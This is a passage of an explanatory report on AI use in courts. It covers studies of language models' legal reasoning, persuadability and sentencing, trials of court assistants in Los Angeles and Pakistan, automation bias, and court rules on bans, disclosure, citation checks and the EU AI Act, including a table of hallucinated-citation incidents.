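The tests of Newsom's method and *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found that the wording of a question can affect a model's answer. A judge still has to choose that wording, and the choice may settle the answer. This undercuts the hope that language models will make interpretation more objective by reducing the judge's own choices. Pruss and Allen criticize that hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

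The choice of model can also determine the answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 answers from five models to a classic question, whether a seller should break a contract for a better offer. A seller has promised goods to one buyer for $100 when another offers $150. The first buyer would have to pay $120 elsewhere, so the seller could break the promise, pay $20 in compensation and still be $30 ahead. Some economists consider this efficient, while others think people should keep their promises.

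When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than rulings, and both are now old, but the gap is a warning for any court that buys an AI system. Either model's answers would have barely varied if it had been asked the same question again, so a judge with access to only one could mistake that model's tendency for what the law requires.

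A model might also favor whichever side has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) proposes a way to measure this, using 15 decisions on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Several models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and other models then ruled. If the winner changes when a more skilled model argues one side, while the facts and the law stay the same, the advocate's skill changed the outcome.

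A judge must be somewhat open to persuasion to give the parties a fair hearing. Suttle and Lillis cite research by Zhao and colleagues (2025), which found that larger models and models that reason before answering were harder to persuade. This resistance could make them either steadier or more stubborn as judges.

Researchers have also compared models with judges on sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that models can sentence more accurately. But this comparison favors the models. If five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, the average is 6, and software that answers 7 is closer to it than four of the five. Such software could reduce arbitrary differences between judges, but if the judges as a group are too harsh, it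 will be too harsh as well. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

Models did much worse when they had to write the kind of ruling a judge would sign. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. The judges who graded the answers warned that one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A busy judge could miss the errors in such a draft.

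### Law students with an AI assistant

The clearest evidence that AI can help people make better decisions comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check whether a company that buys old debts has proved its claim.

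The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, spending an average of four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. In 4%, the company that sued should not have won at all, for instance because it had sued too late. Another 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted the request. If the 4% figure holds for all 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year lose cases they should not have lost, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only seven or eight cases.

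The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks each case against seven requirements, including that the company show every change in the debt's ownership. Case files average 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant recommends an answer and highlights the supporting passages in the file, and a person then decides.

In a controlled experiment with 66 law students, those using an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements where the students had to search through many documents, and there the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

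These tasks suit a language model well because they have definite answers and the evidence is in the file. Three trained law students reviewed each case separately, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer. The researchers also changed the defendants' names to ones that people associate with different races and genders, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy. That is reassuring for checking documents, but deciding whom to believe leaves much more room for bias.

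In earlier experiments that Worledge and colleagues cite, the effect of AI help depended on its form. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 for drafting assignments. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tested AI highlighting and AI summaries on 206 law students reading legal complaints. Highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Perhaps the students did not trust the summaries and read the complaints anyway.

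### 1,559 judges in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan involved sitting judges rather than law students, and it covered their ordinary work, whereas the Los Angeles experiment did not decide real cases. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judiciary to build a chatbot called JudgeGPT. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes before it answers. Judges can open the sources through footnotes.

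The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The largest, with 1,197 judges, received the chatbot JudgeGPT and a course on using it, which included practice in checking its answers. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

Judges who had the chatbot but took only the general course used it little, entering about 25 prompts each, compared with about 212 for those who took the specific course. The specific course also led judges to use the chatbot more for summarizing and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where hallucination is a greater risk.

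The main result was that courts resolved more cases. The estimated increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year, in a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and the specific course by spring 2024.

This figure is doubtful. If all the additional cases came from the trained judges, each of them would have had to resolve about 31% more, or about 36 extra cases a month, since the average judge in the trial decided 115. Yet trained judges entered only about 22 prompts a month over the first 40 weeks, and one prompt probably does not help a judge resolve more than one additional case.

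The result may also partly reflect trained judges passing on what they learned or using other chatbots, since 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT reported using generative AI frequently. The comparison is less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because it is between districts, and the share of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had volunteered. Districts with more trained judges did not show clearly different trends beforehand, which somewhat supports the result.

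Appeals per resolved case did not rise, which is encouraging but indirect evidence on quality, since many errors never lead to an appeal. The study also covers only appeals within the district courts, because higher courts may take years to reverse a decision.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. The model chose the later opinion in 59% of comparisons for judges who had taken the specific course, and in 42% for those without the chatbot. A language model may simply favor text that another model helped to write, and in the Polish study a model's grades differed substantially from human examiners' grades. In Pakistan, though, the model agreed with experienced lawyers 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

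The chat logs are a more reliable record than a survey of what judges asked for. Nearly 60% of prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much input from the judge. Many of those requests count as asking for a recommendation on the five-step scale. Only two of the 112 American judges in the Northwestern survey said they used AI to "make decisions". The figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts prompts and the other judges, but a judge may not think of requesting a draft order as delegating a decision.

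### Automation bias

The average results don't show how often people accept a wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In the Los Angeles cases, a reviewer might show this bias by accepting the assistant's false statement that a debt was recent enough to sue over, or by overlooking a missing signature because the assistant had not flagged it.

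Better average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an AI assistant assesses 95 of 100 requirements correctly. Reviewers working alone get 88 right, including four of the five that the assistant gets wrong. With its help they get 93 right, but only one of those five. They make fewer mistakes overall, but they now get three requirements wrong that they would have gotten right alone, which could hurt the defendants in those cases.

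Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from outside the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation, task monitoring and medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable the user is. By contrast, the research on judges reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of the scores declined over time.

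That finding may not carry over to language models. A judge has to write the whole decision whether or not they follow a risk score, but a judge who rejects a chatbot's draft loses the work it has done. A draft also comes with reasons, which can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations, and others in which evidence users could check reduced the problem. They designed their assistant to quote the case file for this reason. Quotations help less with omissions, such as a document the assistant missed.

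Time pressure probably makes matters worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. Worledge and colleagues call their experiment conservative because the students had more time than court staff do. That is plausible for the benefits, since rushed staff probably make more errors that the assistant could catch. But staff with four minutes per case may also check its recommendations less carefully than the students did.

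Training might help because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a user's first experiences with a system strongly shape later behavior. The Pakistani judges saw examples of both helpful and problematic answers before they used JudgeGPT, but the trial's main outcomes do not include how often they accepted wrong answers. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors in the answers and count how many the judges caught. They could not ethically do this in live cases, and in a mock case the judges would know that nobody's money or freedom was at stake.

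## Rules and safeguards, tested against the failures

Most court rules on AI rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, although nobody has measured how often judges catch them. The rules range from a total ban in one judge's chambers to a reminder that judges answer for whatever they sign. Some were already in force when AI errors appeared in a signed ruling.

### Bans

Judge Neals put his verbal ban on generative AI in writing after the CorMedix opinion. In his letter about the case, Neals (2025) distinguished generative AI from common research tools with built-in AI, which he called unavoidable. That distinction is hard for his clerks to apply, because CoCounsel, the tool behind the errors in the Farris appeal, comes from a standard legal research service.

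California's Judicial Council approved rules and standards in July 2025 that let each court adopt generative AI or ban it, according to *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (Clough, 2025). A court may also allow AI with restrictions. Because each court chooses, a clerk who moves to another California court could face the opposite rule. *AI Task Force Workstreams* (Judicial Council of California, April 2025) describes a model policy that covers all use of generative AI by court staff, but covers judges' use only for tasks other than deciding cases.

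India may go in the other direction. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which the court published for comment in June, contains a presumption in favor of responsible AI use. Anyone who restricts or refuses a tool would have to record the reasons in writing. But a tool would need written approval before use, so an unapproved chatbot would remain off limits.

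### Approved tools only

Except for study, judges in Spain may use only AI systems that the justice authorities or the judicial council supply. The Consejo General del Poder Judicial's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) set this rule, which took effect on January 30, 2026. The council audits the tools that the authorities provide. Judges may use other chatbots for study, such as translating a foreign statute or summarizing a published article, but only with material from public sources and never with anything from a case file.

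The rule mainly protects confidentiality. An approved tool can also hallucinate, and a judge who studies public case law with an outside chatbot could still pick up an invented precedent. However, a court can test an approved tool before judges rely on it, which it cannot do with a chatbot that an intern uses in secret. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026, promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" for the tools the judiciary adopts.

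American federal courts leave more to individual judges. Their interim guidance of July 31, 2025 encourages courts to consider defining what tasks people may use locally approved tools for, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). Judge Rodriguez, who drafts rulings with AI, requires his staff to get his approval for every new tool, Bloomberg Government reports.

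Some federal appeals courts use AI for clerical work. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, describes how the Ninth Circuit uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of that court's appeals in 2025, often by hand. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet procedural and technical rules. If a filing doesn't, the clerk's office asks for a corrected version, so a software mistake should rarely end anyone's appeal.

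### Limits on permitted tasks

The federal interim guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, to AI. It also recommends "extreme caution" when using AI for novel legal questions. That advice fits Demir's experiment, in which models often picked a wrong holding when none of the options was right.

Spain's instruction is more detailed. Judges may use approved systems to find legal sources, organize case documents and prepare internal summaries. A system may also draft a ruling, but only when the judge asks for one, and the judge must be free to change all of it. Judges may not delegate the assessment of evidence or the interpretation of law, which is hard to reconcile with letting a system draft rulings, since a draft usually contains both. A judge can comply by deciding the case before requesting a draft, but the Colombian and Argentine cases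 show how difficult it is for others to tell whether that happened.

India's draft bans some uses outright, including using AI to score the risk that a person will flee or reoffend. COMPAS would probably be illegal under this rule, although the PSA's simple points table might not count as AI. The draft is more lenient about sentencing, where AI could apparently suggest a prison term as long as the judge evaluates the advice independently.

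### Disclosure

In Fulton County, Georgia, two judges require lawyers and self-represented litigants to name any AI tool they used to prepare, draft or review a filing. Schwall (2025) introduced this rule for his own cases in *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*. His colleague Emadi (2026) adopted almost identical wording in a standing order with the same title, twelve weeks after the Georgia Supreme Court's ruling in Payne. Both standing orders apply to proposed orders as well as briefs.

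India's draft regulations would let lawyers prepare pleadings and evidence with AI but require them to tell the court, according to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*. A clause in the definitions also requires AI-generated content to be verified through a central mechanism. Verification could be an enormous task, since the Supreme Court alone had more than 93,000 pending matters in March 2026.

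Singapore requires much less. Parties do not have to declare AI use in advance. If the court asks, they must be able to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them, according to an article by the Indian law firm S.S. Rana & Co. on the legal directory Chambers.

Judges generally have weaker duties to disclose AI use than lawyers do. The American guidance recommends only that judges consider whether to disclose it and to whom. Spain's instruction does not require judges to tell the parties, and judges in England and Wales have no general duty to do so. A losing party may therefore not know that a chatbot summarized the evidence, and would have no particular reason to look for what the summary left out.

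### Certified cite-checks

The Georgia standing orders also require anyone who used AI to certify, under penalty of perjury, that every citation in the filing exists and supports the point, whether it is to a statute, a decision or the record of the case. The certificate could therefore expose a false claim about testimony, which a search of a legal database would miss. Neither judge accepts lack of time or technical expertise as an excuse.

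Requiring the certificate under oath makes carelessness riskier, but a lawyer can sign it without checking anything, as LoDuca's sworn statement in Mata showed. Only people who used AI have to sign, so a lawyer can also avoid the certificate by hiding that use.

The same condition would have left a gap in Torres, the California dog custody case, where one of the fake precedents reportedly came from an online article. A lawyer who copied that precedent into a proposed order could truthfully say that they had not used AI themselves. Requiring a certificate for every citation, whether or not the lawyer used AI, would close this gap, and courts would not have to define AI.

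Courts in England and Wales rely on lawyers' existing duties. The October 2025 guidance for judges states that lawyers are responsible for the material they put before a court and must ensure it is accurate, as quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*.

### Review before a ruling comes out

Spain requires judges to review an AI draft personally, completely and critically. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 requires human review when AI helps with rulings. In Argentina, the Poder Judicial de Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which the province's highest court adopted as Acuerdo 5435, require trained professionals to review all AI output before it enters a case. Under the Spanish and Chubut rules, the reviewer can be the person who asked for the draft, who may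 read it less critically than someone else would.

Wingate (2025) introduced a stronger check after his faulty order: independent review by a second law clerk. The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala forbids using generative AI to draft judgments and requires a person to countersign all AI output. Both rules involve another person, but a countersignature helps only if that person has compared the text with its sources.

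India's national draft requires reasonable care in verifying AI output but lets the responsible officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. It does not specify which reasons are good enough, so a busy judge might cite workload. The judge would still be accountable because, under the draft, a hallucination does not excuse a wrong decision.

### Records, training and discipline

Records of AI use seldom prevent an error, but they help others find out how it happened. Spain requires the operations of approved systems to be traceable, so an investigator should be able to reconstruct how a judge used one. Chubut's directives require neither records nor disclosure, which is partly why the Esquel appeal judges had to draw conclusions from one leftover line.

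India's draft provides for a register of AI systems, a database of incidents, and audits at least once a year. Only the courts could carry out the audits, and they could not share source code or data with outside auditors. S.S. Rana & Co. doubts that the courts have enough technical capacity to do the audits. Outsiders would also have little basis for judging whether a clean result was accurate.

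American federal courts have no policy on marking a corrected opinion to show that its substance has changed, according to Wingate. Without such a mark, readers may not know to look for an earlier version.

Chubut's highest court told its training school to design courses on generative AI. Spain's council must offer such courses, but judges do not have to attend. Training has some experimental support, since a course on the chatbot moved judges in the Pakistani trial toward less risky uses.

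Spanish judges who break the instruction may face discipline. Chubut's directives mention no penalty, but the appeal judges referred the Esquel judge for possible discipline. If someone breaks one of the prohibitions in India's draft, a committee of judges would decide on a remedy. The only remedy the draft names is suspending the AI system.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Such a system must meet requirements such as human oversight, which includes safeguards against automation bias. Recital 61, one of the Act's explanatory passages, adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

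The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how this works:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Drafting judgments, even in small claims | Proofreading a judgment that a judge has written |
| Choosing precedents by analyzing the facts of a case | Searching a database by keyword |
| Summarizing the key arguments in a hearing transcript (possibly) | Transcribing the hearing |
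| Recommending whether a case is admissible | Assigning cases by workload or specialization |

Some of these distinctions would be hard to apply to the known failures. In Esquel, the appeal judges could not tell whether the chatbot had polished the judge's own reasons or composed them. In Europe, a system intended for polishing a judge's reasons would be exempt, while one intended for composing them would be high-risk. Brazil's VICTOR would probably be high-risk, because it sorts appeals by a condition they must meet before the Supreme Court will hear them. By contrast, the Commission treats software that builds a chronology from the evidence as organizing that evidence, although a chronology that omits a crucial event could mislead a judge as badly as a poor summary.

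The classification depends on a system's intended use, so a general chatbot may fall outside the high-risk rules even if a judge uses it to draft a ruling. Spain's instruction covers that situation because it bars judges from giving case data to any outside tool.

The high-risk rules for courts do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason for the delay was that developers lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

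### Which safeguards failed

Every failure in this table happened despite a rule or professional duty that should have prevented it. The last column is a judgment made with hindsight.

| Case | Safeguard in force | How the error got past it | Who caught it | What else would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | A lawyer's duty to check the law before signing | The lawyer who signed looked up none of the cases | The airline's lawyers | A cite-check by a second person |
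| Payne | An office policy against AI, according to the district attorney | A prosecutor used AI, and nobody verified the citations | The Georgia Supreme Court | A cite-check by the judge's staff |
| Torres | The ordinary duty to check citations | A lawyer copied fake cases into the order | The same side, on appeal | A certificate for every citation, with or without AI |
| CorMedix | A verbal AI ban and several levels of review | An intern broke the ban, and the draft reached the docket before review | A defense lawyer | A docketing system that requires a reviewer's approval |
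| Mississippi order | Several levels of review | A clerk used AI, and the draft reached the docket before review | The state's lawyers | A docketing system that requires a reviewer's approval |
| Andhra Pradesh | A judge's ordinary duty to cite real law | The judge relied on four fake judgments | The defendants | A cite-check before signing |
| Esquel | Directives that required validation and forbade delegation | The judge left a chatbot's remark in the ruling | The appeal judges | A second reader |
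| Spain | A law against revealing case facts, and perhaps the approved-tools rule | The magistrate gave case files to ChatGPT | Unclear | A private approved tool for the data, and a second reader for the text |

Chubut's directives were two months old when the Esquel judge issued his ruling. They may have had little time to take effect, but they already required a review that would have revealed the chatbot's remark. They gave the defendant little benefit because breaching them does not by itself annul a ruling.

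Both American orders came out before the federal interim guidance, so they can't show whether it works. They do show a weakness in Neals's response. He strengthened his review process, but the CorMedix draft had not gone through review. A rule barring the clerk's office from docketing an opinion without a reviewer's approval would address this more directly.

Most of the missing safeguards involve a second person, who can also miss errors. The fake cases in Payne got past a prosecutor's office, a judge and the defendant's lawyer. A second reader therefore needs a specific task, such as opening every cited case.

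The table also leaves out incidents where a safeguard worked, such as when a law clerk in the Northwestern survey spotted the fake cases in an AI memo. Nobody outside chambers would normally hear about this, so the record makes every safeguard look less effective than it is.

### The argument over bans

Several judges and law professors told Bloomberg Government that Neals had overreacted. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, said that "the best approach is to run towards technology". David Kemp, who teaches generative AI at Rutgers Law School, called banning it for interns a "knee-jerk reaction" and would prefer to teach them when not to use it. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) describes an event where three judges made a similar case for practical rules in chambers. Everlaw, the host, sells AI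 software to lawyers and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Supporters of AI also argue that a ban would waste time. Rodriguez wrote 130 pages of findings without AI, released them, and then had an AI tool draft findings from the public documents in the case. He estimated that courts could issue such a ruling in two months instead of ten, including checks. Saving eight months would matter a great deal to the parties, but this is one judge's estimate from one case. Rodriguez also knew the case well when he assessed the AI draft, which would make its errors easier to spot.

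Another objection is that bans lead people to hide their AI use. The CorMedix case fits this objection, because the intern had a reason to keep quiet about using a chatbot and the clerks didn't suspect it. But allowing AI does not solve the problem either. The Esquel judge worked under directives that allowed AI, and he still did not disclose his use of it. Wingate's letter mentions no ban in his chambers, and the clerk's draft contained the same kind of errors as the intern's.

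The repeated failure of the duty to verify is the best argument for a ban, but it is a better argument for independent checks, since a person who ignores a duty to verify may ignore a ban as well. The English High Court found guidance alone insufficient in Ayinde, and Senator Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies after the two American orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A ban is most defensible for interns, who have the least experience in spotting a false precedent, but the judge would still need to look for violations, and interns would need to know the rule. The president of the Association of American Law Schools told Bloomberg Government that guidance on AI is "all over the place".

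### The argument over disclosure

A disclosure notice is useful if it helps the judge identify filings that need extra attention. As AI becomes part of ordinary research and writing software, the notice may appear on almost every filing. If lawyers in general used AI as widely as the summer associates in the survey that Hicks cites, and all complied with the Georgia orders, only a few briefs would lack a notice. S.S. Rana & Co. raises a related objection that India's draft could cover routine, low-risk uses.

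The burden is heaviest for people without lawyers. Under the Georgia orders, a self-represented tenant who used ChatGPT would have to swear that each case supports the point it is cited for. That takes legal judgment, and the tenant probably has no access to a paid database. Free databases have gaps that can make a real case look fake. A tenant who takes the oath seriously might delete a real precedent or decide not to mention the AI at all.

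A rule that exempted self-represented litigants would miss most of the known American cases. Their opponents also have to pay someone to look for the fake cases, and some have little money themselves. Singapore's approach seems a sensible compromise, because the court requires an explanation only when it has a question. Like most sanctions, this approach depends on somebody first noticing a suspicious passage.

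These disagreements have slowed US federal rulemaking. Law360 reports that officials are struggling with the burden on litigators and with how to define AI. The judiciary's AI task force has made 30 recommendations and expects to present more within a year, InternetUA reports.

### Evidence on compliance

There is very little data on whether people follow these rules. The Administrative Office acknowledged that it does not systematically track what federal judges do about AI errors in filings. Its interim guidance was still unpublished in September 2026. Outsiders know it mainly from the summary in the office's letter, so they cannot properly compare it with what judges do. In India, S.S. Rana & Co. cites a February 2026 study that found that courts' adoption of AI was largely ad hoc and poorly documented.

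In the Northwestern survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of the federal judges allowed their staff to use AI, according to Bloomberg Government, but about 40% said others in their chambers used it for legal research. Some of the difference may come from chambers with no policy, and some judges may also have known that their staff were using AI without permission. The survey could not count staff who, like Neals's intern, had told no one.

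Disclosure rules would be easier to study. Researchers could run Shah and Levy's AI-text detector on filings submitted to judges who require disclosure and count how many flagged filings include a notice. If few do, the people who comply are mostly those who were already willing to disclose their AI use.
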